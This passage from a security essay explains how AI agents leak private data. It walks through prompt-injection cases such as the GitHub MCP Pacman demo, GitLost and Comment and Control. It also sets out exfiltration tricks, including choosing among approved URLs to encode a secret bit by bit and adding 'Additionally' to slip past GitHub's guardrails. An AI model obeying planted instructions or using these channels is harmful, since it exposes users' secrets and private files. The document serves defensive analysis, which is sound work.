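2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the index. If it is there, the agent can open it without asking.
3. If it isn't there, the system either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. The warning explains that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation, and the user can then decide whether to open it.

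An attacker's URL with a user's email address appended would fail at step 2, because the crawler could not have found that URL before the agent wrote it.

OpenAI gives two reasons why a simpler defence, a list of trusted sites, falls short. Many respectable sites have *redirects*, links that immediately forward the visitor elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site can lead to the attacker's. A strict list also blocks much of the ordinary web, which leads to frequent warnings and careless clicking. The basic difference is that a list restricts only the site, not the rest of the address, where the data goes.

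OpenAI acknowledges that the check is meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address. It doesn't make the page's content trustworthy or prevent prompt injection, and it doesn't hide the visit. If the agent opens a well-known public page about ending a lease early, the check approves the address, and the site's operator can still see that someone requested the page.

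Anthropic uses a related rule for Claude's chat app. According to Willison (2026), the fetching tool can open only exact addresses that the user has typed or that Claude's search tool has returned. This blocks addresses that the model has assembled from private data, however persuasive the attacker's instructions are. But in July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a loophole in the rule and used it to make Claude leak personal information.

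### How much a choice among approved addresses can carry

Even a perfect exact-match rule can let some information leak. The agent can't write data into an address, but it can reveal information by choosing which approved address to open. If an attacker owns two pages in the index, the agent can open one for "yes" and the other for "no".

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A visit to one of N approved addresses can carry up to log₂ N bits, and k visits can carry up to k × log₂ N bits if the agent may repeat addresses and the attacker sees the visits in order. The table applies this to a secret code of ten random characters, each a lower-case letter or a digit, which contains about 51.7 bits.

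| Approved addresses the attacker can watch | Most bits per visit | Fewest visits to send the code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 52 |
| 36 | 5.17 | 10 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 3 |

In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger proposes the method in the second row, which uses one address for each letter and digit. He first described it in 2023, and OpenAI's paper also acknowledges it. The owner of a large blog probably has 36 pages in the index already. The attacker would then use prompt injection to teach the model which page stands for which character. These figures are upper limits, since the model may make mistakes and some requests may never reach the attacker. Even at these limits, the check is worth having, because without it a single request could carry a whole paragraph.

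Rehberger proposes two fixes that would keep the attacker from seeing two requests for the same address. The system could save a copy of each page and reuse it for a few minutes, or refuse to open the same full address more than once in a session. Either would stop the simplest version of the attack, because spelling out a code such as "aa7" requires opening the page for "a" twice.

In theory the remedies hinder a determined attacker much less than that suggests. With 36 addresses and no repeats, ten visits in a known order can still carry 49.7 bits, so the attacker needs only one more visit to receive the code. The attacker loses more if the requests also arrive out of order, which Rehberger says can happen. The attacker then learns only which of the 36 pages the agent opened, which is at most 36 bits in the whole session. But an attacker with 360 indexed pages could assign one to each possible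 character in each of the ten positions, and would then need neither repeats nor a reliable order. The remedies mainly raise the number of pages an attacker has to prepare. A limit on how many pages an agent may open on one site would directly reduce the amount of information the attacker can receive, but it would also make it harder for agents to read many pages there when they have a good reason to.

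Rehberger considers the check a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex but doesn't solve the problem. He had reported the original weakness to OpenAI in early 2023, and the company added a first version of its defence that December, but not to the macOS and iOS apps. He still worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check and may build features that bypass it.

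## Tool results that reappear in shared chats, logs and saved records

OpenAI's link check limits what an agent can send out in a URL, but it doesn't affect the result that comes back. A host may show that result in a chat, write it to a log or save it in a file, each of which has its own readers. The *second audience* of a result is everyone who did not make the request but can see a place where the result is displayed, logged or stored. Users tend to overlook these people because an answer on their own screen looks private.

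### One member's access in a group channel

Suppose a company adds an agent to a chat channel with 40 members, and the agent uses the login of Priya, who runs payroll. Tom asks in the channel why salaries will be late this month. The agent searches the files that Priya can open, finds a memo about a cash shortage and posts a summary. The file server applied its rules correctly, since Priya is allowed to read the memo. But the other 39 members can now read the summary, and so can people who join later if the channel shows them its history.

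Everyone in the channel can see the agent's answer, but nothing in this setup checks whether they are all allowed to see what the agent's login can find. Using the login of whoever asks would fix Tom's case, but it wouldn't help if Priya asked the question herself and forgot who else was in the channel.

The GitLost attack on GitHub's AI agent exploited the same mismatch in public. According to GitGuardian, researchers at Noma Labs opened a plausible-looking issue in an organisation's public repository, with instructions to retrieve information from the organisation's other repositories. GitHub's guardrails stopped some versions of the text, but adding the word "Additionally" got past them. The agent fetched the README, or introductory file, of a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. This was an attack through an issue tracker rather than an innocent question in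 a chat, but the agent was in much the same position as Priya's, with access to private files and a reply box that outsiders could read.

### Conversations shared by link

Users who deliberately share a conversation can also misjudge how many people will see it. Many chat apps let a user share a whole conversation through an unlisted link. Recipients may see more than the answer the user wanted to pass on, because earlier replies can quote emails or files that the agent read through its tools.

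In July 2025, people discovered thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations in Google search results. OpenAI had offered a checkbox that let search engines find a shared conversation, and some users had evidently ticked it without understanding what it did. OpenAI withdrew the option at the end of the month. In August 2025, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok's share button created a page that search engines could index, without users ticking anything. Many users probably thought they were sending a link to one person.

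### Build logs and developer dashboards

When a programmer changes a project, a server often builds and tests the new version and records the output in a *build log*. A public project's build logs are usually public. In March 2025, an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a component that more than 23,000 GitHub repositories used in their builds, so that it printed the server's keys into the log. GitHub blanks out known secrets in logs, mostly by matching their exact text, but the attacker's code encoded the keys before printing them. An agent could accidentally get a key past the same filter, for example by splitting it across two lines of a summary.

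Agents now run inside these builds, where they can reach the same keys. Microsoft (2026) examined Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in GitHub's build system. The software removed keys from the environment of commands the agent ran, but it didn't protect the agent's file-reading tool in the same way. That tool could open `/proc/self/environ`, where Linux lists a running program's settings, and return the project's Anthropic key as an ordinary tool result. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128. Microsoft showed that the agent could read the key, not that the key leaked into a log, but an agent can repeat a key from a tool result in whatever it writes next.

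Companies that build agents also keep private records of what their agents do, which developers read on a dashboard when something goes wrong. These developers belong to the second audience, and the dashboard can extend that audience. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* demonstrates this with a mock app that checks the identity of a bank's customers. The app's assistant read six sources, one of them containing an attacker's instructions. It then wrote a reply with an image whose address was on the attacker's site and included the customer's personal data. A second model in the app flagged the reply as malicious and blocked it, so the image never loaded for the user.

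The app blocked the reply and flagged the conversation, but the reply was still in OpenAI's log. When a developer opened the log to investigate the flag, the log viewer requested the image, which sent the data to the attacker, as a link preview can. A user who gives a strange reply a thumbs-down could also lead a developer to open the log and cause the same leak.

PromptArmor reported the problem in November 2025 through Bugcrowd, a firm that screens such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd closed the report as not applicable. OpenAI reopened it on 22 January 2026, after PromptArmor published its findings, and indicated that it was working on a fix. A log viewer that showed replies as plain text would not have requested the image, though developers would still have seen the customer's data.

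### A tool server that mixes up its users

A fault in a tool server can expose tool results to people who were not meant to see them. A remote server often handles many users at once and has to use the right person's login for each request. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) records that GitHub's own MCP server failed to do this.

The server has an optional lockdown mode to defend against prompt injection. In public repositories, this mode filters out text written by people who lack permission to change the code. To apply the filter, the server queries GitHub about permissions. When it ran as a shared web service, it made all these queries over a single connection that used the first user's credentials. If Ana connected first and Ben second, the server made Ben's lockdown queries with Ana's credentials.

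GitLab's advisory does not report any data leak, and the fault affected only the lockdown queries. More generally, if Ben's query runs with Ana's credentials, it can return something that only Ana may see. Ben could not notice, because the tool's name, description and arguments would all look normal. A designer who uses those details to work out who can see the output is therefore assuming that the server keeps its users apart.

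### Claude Code's "don't ask again" file

Claude Code normally asks the developer before it runs a command. One possible answer is "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule in a file called `.claude/settings.local.json` inside the project's folder. According to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), the rule is sometimes a general pattern but often the full command, word for word. Suppose a developer asks the agent to check a database. The agent proposes a command that includes the password, she approves it permanently, and the file then contains something like this:

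```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(PGPASSWORD=example-password psql -h db.example.com)"]
  }
}
```

The developer meant to approve an action, but she also stored her password in plain text. Even specialists miss this. In February 2026, a security professional at ironPeak described approving commands after glancing at them for half a second, then finding a file containing database passwords and keys in a repository's history.

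The file is supposed to stay on the developer's computer. Programmers use a program called git to record versions of a project, and git skips any file on its ignore lists. Claude Code adds the settings file to the developer's global ignore list, which applies to all repositories on that computer. It doesn't add the file to the project's own list, `.gitignore`, which travels with the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, lists three situations in which the global list fails:

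- The folder becomes a git repository only after Claude Code has created the file.
- Someone copies the project to another computer, which doesn't have the global entry.
- Someone has already committed the file, meaning saved it into the project's history. Git then ignores the ignore lists for that file and keeps recording changes to it, including each newly approved command.

The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for the file between 1 and 3 November 2026. Its counts, as they appear in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), are:

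| Where Apiiro looked | What it found |
|---|---|
| 104,185 current copies of `settings.local.json` | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files |
| Earlier versions of the file | 734 more secrets, in 509 repositories |
| 76,011 copies of `settings.json`, which teams share on purpose | Secrets in 298 files |
| All of these, plus saved agent transcripts and similar records | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories |

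Apiiro's total of 2,539 secrets consists of 1,379 in 1,122 local settings files and 1,160 elsewhere. Some press reports give different figures. For example, InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) incorrectly gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the settings files.

About 1.1% of the current copies contained a secret. The risk grows as a developer approves more commands and the file gets larger. Cornelißen reports that a tenth of the files over 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. The secrets included 379 database passwords and 43 logins for public servers, and the owners of the files included 63 organisations. One file contained the owner's password for a medical-records database.

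Apiiro did not test the credentials, so some may have been out of date. It counted a value as a secret if it matched a provider's key format or appeared with the address of a public server. One organisation it notified confirmed that its key still worked. Apiiro sells security products and has an interest in alarming findings, but its counts come from public files that others can search.

IT Post reports that gitleaks, a common open-source scanner, flagged 564 of the 1,122 files, and TruffleHog, another common scanner, flagged 643. Only 300 files were flagged by both, so running the two together catches noticeably more, 907 files, but still misses 215. Scanners can miss a password typed after `PGPASSWORD=` because it has no fixed format and can look like any other word.

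### Anthropic's response

Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reproduces a 7 November Hacker News reply by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny wrote that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets and that the team was looking into ways to prevent the problem. He argued that people must have created the files in these cases and checked them in by hand, because Claude Code adds the file to an ignore list when it creates one. He also recommended secret scanning and Claude Code's auto mode, in which classifiers handle routine approvals instead of saved rules.

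The claim about manual check-ins is too strong. In Cornelißen's three situations, a file that Claude Code created can end up in a repository without anyone deciding to publish it. Apiiro traced 1,105 of the repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file. This suggests that the agent often took part in saving the secrets to the project's history, though it doesn't establish who first added the file, since git records later changes automatically. According to Cornelißen, Claude Code's commit instructions warn the model about other files that commonly hold credentials, but not about this one.

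Auto mode may reduce the number of saved commands, but a reader pointed out that a sensitive command can still end up in the same file when auto mode asks for approval. Cherny called this a "good catch" and mentioned two ideas to prototype, making auto mode catch such cases and adding basic secret scanning, but gave no date. Users had reported the behaviour as early as August 2025, and a bot closed that report in January after 60 days without activity.

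Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code wrote full approved commands to a project file by default. Apiiro reproduced this behaviour with the recent models Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which indicates that it comes from the host and not from a particular model. A better model might put fewer passwords into commands, but the host would still save the commands in full.

### When a private folder becomes public

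When Claude Code saved a command to the settings file, often only the developer could open that file, so a check of who could see it would have found no problem. The file became public later, when the folder containing it became public.

This can happen even if the repository stays private, because a developer may publish a package straight from the project folder to npm, a public registry for JavaScript code. SecurityBrief's *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (2026) explains that the package can include the settings file unless the developer excludes it in `.npmignore` or the package's configuration. Git's global ignore list doesn't help, because npm doesn't use it.

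Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a scanner that the security company built to measure this after Kirill Efimov spotted the files in published packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that the scanner found the file in 428 of roughly 46,500 packages, and that 33 of the files, in 30 packages, held live credentials. That is about one file in 13, a much higher share than Apiiro found on GitHub, though the two companies searched different collections and may have counted differently.

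It is unfair to blame a tool's designer when an owner knowingly chooses to publish a record. But a developer who publishes a package is thinking about the code, and the settings file goes with it in a hidden folder that she may never have opened. Developers routinely publish project folders, so a designer can be sure that some will become public, even without knowing which ones.

The audience of a stored result therefore includes everyone who can open any copy of it, for as long as the content matters. Here is how that audience might grow for one saved password:

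| Time | Event | Who can read the password in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The developer approves the command | The developer |
| Week 2 | She uploads the folder to a private repository | Colleagues with access, and GitHub |
| Month 3 | A contractor joins the project | The contractor as well |
| Month 6 | The company makes the repository public | Everyone |
| Month 13 | The developer deletes the file | Everyone, through the project's history |

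The seven months between publication and deletion are realistic. In half of the repositories that Apiiro examined, the file with the secret had been there for at least 217 days, and in 118 of them for more than a year. Apiiro also found the same secrets in 211 forks (copies made by other people) of 74 repositories. The original owner can't edit these forks.

Apiiro therefore advises developers to change every password and key the file has ever held, and only then clean up the repository. Strangers can still read the old ones but can't use them. The same advice applies to other records that agents keep in project folders. Radware's *The New .env* reports live keys in instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which coding agents read at the start of every session. Some of these keys were in notes on how to fix an invalid key.

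A saved transcript can contain whatever the agent's tools returned, such as a customer's address or diagnosis. Unlike a leaked credential, a diagnosis can't be replaced, so who might gain access to such a record in later years matters as much as who has access on the first day.

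## Why permission to act does not settle who will see the result

The developer in the Claude Code example had approved every command that ended up in her settings file. Her approval determined what the agent could do, but not who could later read the file. *Permission* is about whether an agent may perform an operation, while the audience is everyone who can see the content if it does.

A system usually checks permission just before a tool call by comparing the agent's credentials with a list of allowed operations. The list might let an agent read files in one repository and post comments in another, but it doesn't record which files may appear in the comments. An agent that can read 50 repositories and post in 10 places has only 60 permissions to review, while content can take 500 routes from a source to a destination (50 × 10). Whether a route is acceptable depends on who can read the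 source and who can read the destination.

Employees can have the same mix of permissions. An engineer may be able to read private code and post on a public forum, and her company trusts her not to post the code there. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive, who argues that "the private repo was never a security boundary". Malhotra sees it as an organisational boundary that held only while every reader was a human employee. That slightly overstates the case, since the private setting still stops strangers from opening the repository themselves. But it never controlled what authorised readers did with the contents, and an agent is an authorised reader that may follow a stranger's instructions.

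### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, named this problem long before language models. It describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, at the company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

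A *confused deputy* is a program with legitimate authority that someone else induces to use that authority on their behalf. In Hardy's example, the operating system checked whether a compiler could write to a file, when it should have checked whether the compiler's user could. Hardy proposed using a *capability*, which combines a file's name with the right to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output with the user's rights and statistics with its own.

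An agent that reads a stranger's text while logged in as its owner is in the same position as the compiler. The equivalent remedy would be for the agent to act on that text with only the stranger's rights. This is feasible when the stranger's message starts the agent, because the host can identify who wrote it. It is much harder when the owner starts the agent and the agent comes across the stranger's text partway through a task. The model works from one stream of text, so the host can't reliably determine which words led to which tool call.

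Noma Labs, which discovered GitLost, compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ objects that programmers fixed SQL injection by separating data from commands, whereas people give an agent text because they want it to follow the instructions in it. This objection is strong for a bot that answers requests from the public, but weaker for an agent that only has to summarise a bug report, because the agent doesn't need to follow any instructions in the report.

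The confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its authority, explains attacks but not accidental exposure. In PixelLeak, the agents used their own users' authority for those users' tasks, but strangers could still open the screenshots.

### From a public issue to a public pull request

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated such an attack through GitHub's official MCP server. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. The attack had four steps, all of which GitHub's access rules allowed:

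| Step | Why GitHub allowed it | Who can see the content on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue in the public repository, containing instructions for agents | Anyone can open an issue there | Everyone |
| The owner asks Claude to look at the open issues, and Claude reads this one | The owner's login can read issues | Everyone |
| Claude reads the private repositories | The owner's login can read them | The owner |
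| Claude opens a pull request in the public repository with what it found | The owner's login can open pull requests | Everyone |

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the fictional owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. The host, Claude Desktop, asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even an attentive user might have confirmed these calls, because reading a repository and opening a pull request are ordinary steps for an agent working through issues. Only the text of the pull request shows the leak.

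No tool in the demonstration was malicious or faulty. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't solve the problem just by changing its server, because the problem arises from how the agent combines operations. That is true when the agent reads private data through one company's server and posts it through another's, but it seems too strong here, since GitHub's server handled both the reading and the posting, and GitHub knows which repositories are private.

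### "Every step was authorised, so the outcome was too"

Someone reading the log of the Pacman incident could defend the agent by pointing out that its owner had let it read private repositories and open public pull requests, and that it did nothing else. On this view, the owner authorised the leak, even though it was unwelcome.

The defence assumes that a series of permitted steps always has a permitted outcome. This is true of steps that don't affect each other, such as renaming one file and deleting another. But reading a private file changes what a later post can reveal. Although Claude had permission to create a public pull request all along, the pull request could expose the salary only after Claude had opened the private repositories.

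The missing check is easy to write down. Let R(x) be the set of people entitled to read some content x, and let A(d) be the set of people who can see whatever the agent posts at a destination d. Posting x at d keeps the content within its intended audience only if

A(d) ⊆ R(x),

which means that everyone who can see the destination is also entitled to read the content. GitHub checked that the owner's login could read x and that it could post at d. Neither check compares the two sets. In the Pacman example, R(x) was one person and A(d) was everyone with a web browser.

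An owner who gives one session permission to read private data and to write publicly hasn't necessarily accepted the combination. Some owners have, for example if they want an agent to write public release notes from private tickets. But people often grant permissions at different times for different tasks, and a list of permissions doesn't show them what the combination makes possible. The account owner may also have no right to accept it, since a private repository can contain a customer's data.

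Permission to read private files and permission to post publicly are much safer in separate sessions than in one. An agent that reads the files in one session has nothing private to post in the next, unless it saved notes from the first.

### GitLost

In the GitLost attack of July 2026, the agent followed nearly the same route without its owner asking it anything. The attack targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that starts an AI agent when something happens in a repository. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes the workflow that Noma tested. When someone was assigned to an issue, the workflow read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

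Noma's issue looked like a request from a sales executive. After GitHub's automation assigned the issue, the agent published the private repository's README without anyone's approval. A README is often fairly harmless, but the agent had access to other kinds of files too.

The workflow did not have this access by default. According to GitHub's documentation, an agent can read only public repositories and the one it runs in, unless an owner supplies an extra credential for other private repositories. This requirement probably reduces the number of organisations at risk. But owners can have good reasons to add the credential, for example so that an agent answering bug reports can check whether a fault comes from a private library.

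Noma proposed that GitHub add a note to its documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web reported that GitHub had not added one and had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. A note would not stop an attack, but it could warn the person adding the credential, who is well placed to notice that the agent also posts in public.

### Comment and Control

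In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, showed that strangers could steal credentials from three companies' agents in a similar way. The agents ran in GitHub's build system, where the keys they needed were within reach. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, describe the attacks and the companies' responses:

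| Agent | Where the attacker's instructions were | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | Paid $100, rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | Paid $1,337 and added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display | Paid $500 and classed the problem as a known architectural limitation |

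Guan named the method "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" servers that attackers often use to direct hacked machines. This attack needs no such server, because the attacker writes the instructions on GitHub and the agent publishes the stolen key there, for example in its review of the pull request. The attacker can then change the title back to something innocent and delete the agent's message. The first two agents start automatically when someone opens a pull request or comments, so the victim doesn't have to do anything. Copilot starts only when the victim assigns it the issue, but the victim can't see the instructions.

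The fixes were narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool should still work in principle with different wording, though he had not tried a full bypass. Google gave its agent new instructions but left it with the same tools. More usefully, Anthropic's documentation advises owners to use the tool only on trusted pull requests and to make outside contributors wait for a maintainer's approval. That would stop a stranger from starting the agent, if owners follow the advice.

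Lyons reports that none of the companies published a security advisory or an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. Guan objected that some users had locked their projects to a vulnerable version and might never find out.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gives a name to the three conditions for theft that the Model Context Protocol blog cites. An attacker needs all three, because without access to private data there is nothing to steal, without exposure to untrusted content the attacker can't instruct the agent, and without external communication the data can't get out. In Willison's earlier post, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, his main worry had been that users would meet all three conditions by combining several servers, but GitHub's server met them by itself.

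Designers can easily misjudge the third condition because "external communication" suggests a web request to the attacker's computer. In these cases, the attackers only needed the agent to post on a GitHub page that they could open. Copilot's agent had a firewall, and GitHub (2026) lists one among the safeguards of Agentic Workflows. A firewall can block requests to the attacker's computer, but an agent that works on GitHub has to be able to reach GitHub.

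A comment on the same platform therefore counts as external communication, and Willison counts pull requests too. More exactly, the condition is met when the agent can put content somewhere an outsider can read it. That depends on who has access to the destination, and more people will if, for example, the owner makes a private repository public.

Willison observes that vendors usually respond to such attacks by blocking the route the data took. They can do this for a link preview, but a bot that answers the public's bug reports has to read strangers' text and reply where strangers can see it. Access to private data is the only one of the three capabilities that the bot's designer can remove without defeating its purpose.

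The trifecta describes what an attacker could do, not how often an attack succeeds. Models and filters stop some attempts, as GitHub's guardrails did in Noma's tests. But a stranger can open another issue with almost no effort. Willison calls stopping 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade" in web security. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times against a filter with that success rate has a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

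### Limiting an agent to one repository

Invariant Labs, which sells software for monitoring agents, proposes a rule that stops an agent from using more than one repository in a session. The rule compares the repository named in each call with those in earlier calls. It would have stopped the Pacman attack when Claude tried to access the first private repository, and a similar limit would have stopped GitLost. In Agentic Workflows, the setting `allowed-repos: current` imposes this limit, but the default is `all`, which allows everything the agent's credential gives it access to.

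Invariant Labs' rule is stricter than it needs to be. It prevents an agent working on private code from looking at a public library on GitHub, even though doing so exposes no private text. It also doesn't cover private material outside a second repository, such as the keys in Comment and Control, which were on the machine where the agent ran. Because the rule applies only to a list of repository operations, an agent could read one private repository and then send its contents by email.

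### Separate credentials for reading and posting

An owner can also give the agent a credential that only reads and leave the posting to another program. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how Agentic Workflows do this:

1. The agent reads from GitHub but can't write to it. It puts any comment it wants to post in a queue.
2. After the agent has finished, a separate program checks the queue. It confirms that the workflow may make this kind of change, enforces a limit on the number of changes, and removes secrets and other unwanted patterns, such as web addresses.
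3. Whatever passes these checks appears on GitHub.

This prevents a hijacked agent from deleting files or posting hundreds of comments. GitHub also keeps the keys for the model and the tool servers outside the container where the agent runs. This is a good defence against the kind of theft in Comment and Control, because the agent has no access to the keys and so can't publish them.

But GitLost succeeded against Agentic Workflows. The workflow had permission to comment, it posted a single comment, and a README normally contains no keys, so there was little to trigger the checks. Splitting the credentials between a program that reads and a program that posts doesn't help if the first passes private text to the second. The second program would need information about where the text came from and who can see the destination.

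GitHub knew some of this. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the system labelled and tracked data from private repositories but did not yet stop it from reaching unauthorised destinations. That seems to have changed. On 12 July 2026, within a week of Noma's disclosure, GitHub merged a pull request, *feat* (2026), which lets owners opt out of default limits on flows from private repositories to public places. The timing may be a coincidence, since the specification already defined these limits. Owners who run workflows in strict mode can't turn the limits off altogether, but they can exempt particular servers.

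### Secret scanning

Since August 2025, GitHub's remote MCP server has scanned the inputs of tool calls that involve public repositories. If it finds a password or key, it blocks the call. The protection is on by default, and according to GitHub's guide to push protection, it also covers private repositories that have the company's paid security product. Some users can bypass a block after reviewing it.

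Scanning catches working keys pasted into issues, a mistake that people and agents both make often. It would not have protected the owner in the Pacman example, because a salary and a plan to emigrate don't look like keys. GitHub acknowledges in its announcement that the feature won't stop leaks of other information or cover channels it doesn't scan. An agent that posts through the command line instead of the MCP server, for example, uses a different channel. Attackers can also disguise a key. Guan got past three protections in Copilot's agent, including a secret scanner.

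### Lockdown mode

In December 2025, GitHub added an optional lockdown mode to its MCP server that limits what an agent reads, whereas secret scanning checks what it sends (GitHub, 2025). In a public repository, the agent gets an error when it tries to read an issue written by someone without permission to change the code, and it sees other issues without such people's comments. Private repositories work as before.

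Lockdown mode would have stopped the Pacman attack at the second step, leaving aside the fault that mixed up users' credentials. It helps less when a user asks an agent to look at a repository the attacker owns. The attacker can change the code there, so lockdown mode treats the attacker's text as trusted.

Lockdown mode is also unsuitable for many of the agents that most need protection. GitHub's page on lockdown mode lists sorting issues and detecting spam among the tasks for which owners can safely turn it off if they have other controls. An agent can't sort strangers' bug reports without reading them. GitLost exploited a workflow of this kind.

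In March 2026, GitHub stopped turning on lockdown mode automatically in Agentic Workflows and replaced it with a more adjustable filter, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026). The filter ranks content by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. In public repositories, the agent sees only content from the owner, members and collaborators by default. This default should have hidden a stranger's issue from the agent in GitLost, so Noma's workflow probably had a less strict setting or received the issue's text by a route that the filter didn't cover.

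GitHub Next says this filter can't prevent leaks between repositories. The filter reduces the chance that an agent reads hostile instructions, but it doesn't check what the agent posts. If a maintainer asks an agent to explain a crash in a public issue, and the agent copies a customer's address from a private log, the filter won't remove anything, because everyone involved is trusted.

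## What protocol labels say about a tool's visibility

To keep the customer's address out of the issue, the host would have to detect that the issue is public before the comment is posted. It could check the description that a tool server supplies with each tool. In MCP, this description can include *tool annotations*, which are labels about how the tool behaves. Four of them are true-or-false hints that a host can use to decide, for example, whether to ask the user before a call, but none of the four identifies who will see the content.

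### The four hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had the same four hints since its March 2025 revision. The definitions and defaults below come from its schema, which specifies the format of every message. The last column gives a case in which the hint does not indicate who can see the tool's output.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | A search can be read-only, but the search company still receives the query |
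| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, where false means that it only adds them | True | A public post only adds something |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False | Making a repository public twice exposes it no more than doing so once |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | True | The external entity could be one company or everyone on the internet |

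The second and third hints apply only to tools that aren't read-only.

The imaginary `file_bug` tool, which filed the developer's crash report, could honestly carry these labels:

```json
{
  "name": "file_bug",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The labels would be the same whether the agent filed the report in a public repository or a private one. They apply to the tool as a whole, but the audience depends on the arguments of each call, so choosing the true and false values more carefully can't fix this.

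Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, reach a similar conclusion while studying a different problem, how to keep a long task consistent when some of its steps fail. In one example, an agent withdraws an offer to a supplier after the supplier has already acted on it. The agent can cancel its own step but not the supplier's reaction. Trofimov and Novikov see only one protection, controlling whether and when outsiders can observe an action, and they find that no MCP hint covers this.

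### Four readings of `openWorldHint`

`openWorldHint` comes closest to describing an audience, but people disagree about what it means. MCP's own examples treat a web search as open-world and a memory tool as closed-world. A March 2026 post on the MCP blog says "external" can mean outside the company's network or outside the user's computer, depending on where the server runs, and recommends treating anything external as a possible source of untrusted text. So even within MCP, the hint covers both where a tool reaches and whether its output might contain untrusted text.

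OpenAI requires the hint from developers who publish plugins for ChatGPT, and it reworded the hint's definition during 2026. In May, OpenAI's *Reference* applied the hint to a tool that "publishes content or reaches outside the current user's account", so that ChatGPT would summarise the impact before asking for approval. By August, OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation required it for any tool that interacts with external systems or accounts, which could describe almost every remote service. The narrower November version of OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* reserves the hint for "public or open-ended entities", such as web search and arbitrary destinations. A tool confined to a private account, workspace or catalogue may set the hint to false, even if another company hosts it.

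In December 2025, omgitsads, a developer of GitHub's MCP server, proposed a different use for the hint. *Add open world hints for tools* (omgitsads, 2025) would add it to about 60 tools that read from GitHub, because their results contain text that users wrote. Sam Morrow, a reviewer at GitHub, questioned whether this made sense for projects, which might exist only inside paying organisations. omgitsads replied that a project's title and description can still contain arbitrary text. On this reading, the hint warns about the text a tool brings in and doesn't indicate who can see what is sent out. GitHub had not merged the change by February 2026.

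The table applies the four readings to five tools. The definitions mention only the web search, so the entries for the other tools are interpretations. They assume that a tool that saves or posts something returns only a confirmation or a link.

| Tool | Who can see the content | MCP: external entities | OpenAI, May: publishing, or reaching beyond the account | OpenAI, November: public or open-ended | GitHub proposal: returns user-written text |
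|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | The search company | True | True | True | True |
| Save a private note | The user and the notes company | Probably false | False | False | False |
| Post to the whole company | All employees and the chat company | Depends on what counts as external | True | False | False |
| Open a public issue | Everyone | True | True | True | False |
| Upload to an unlisted link | Anyone who gets the link | Probably true | Probably true | Unclear | False |

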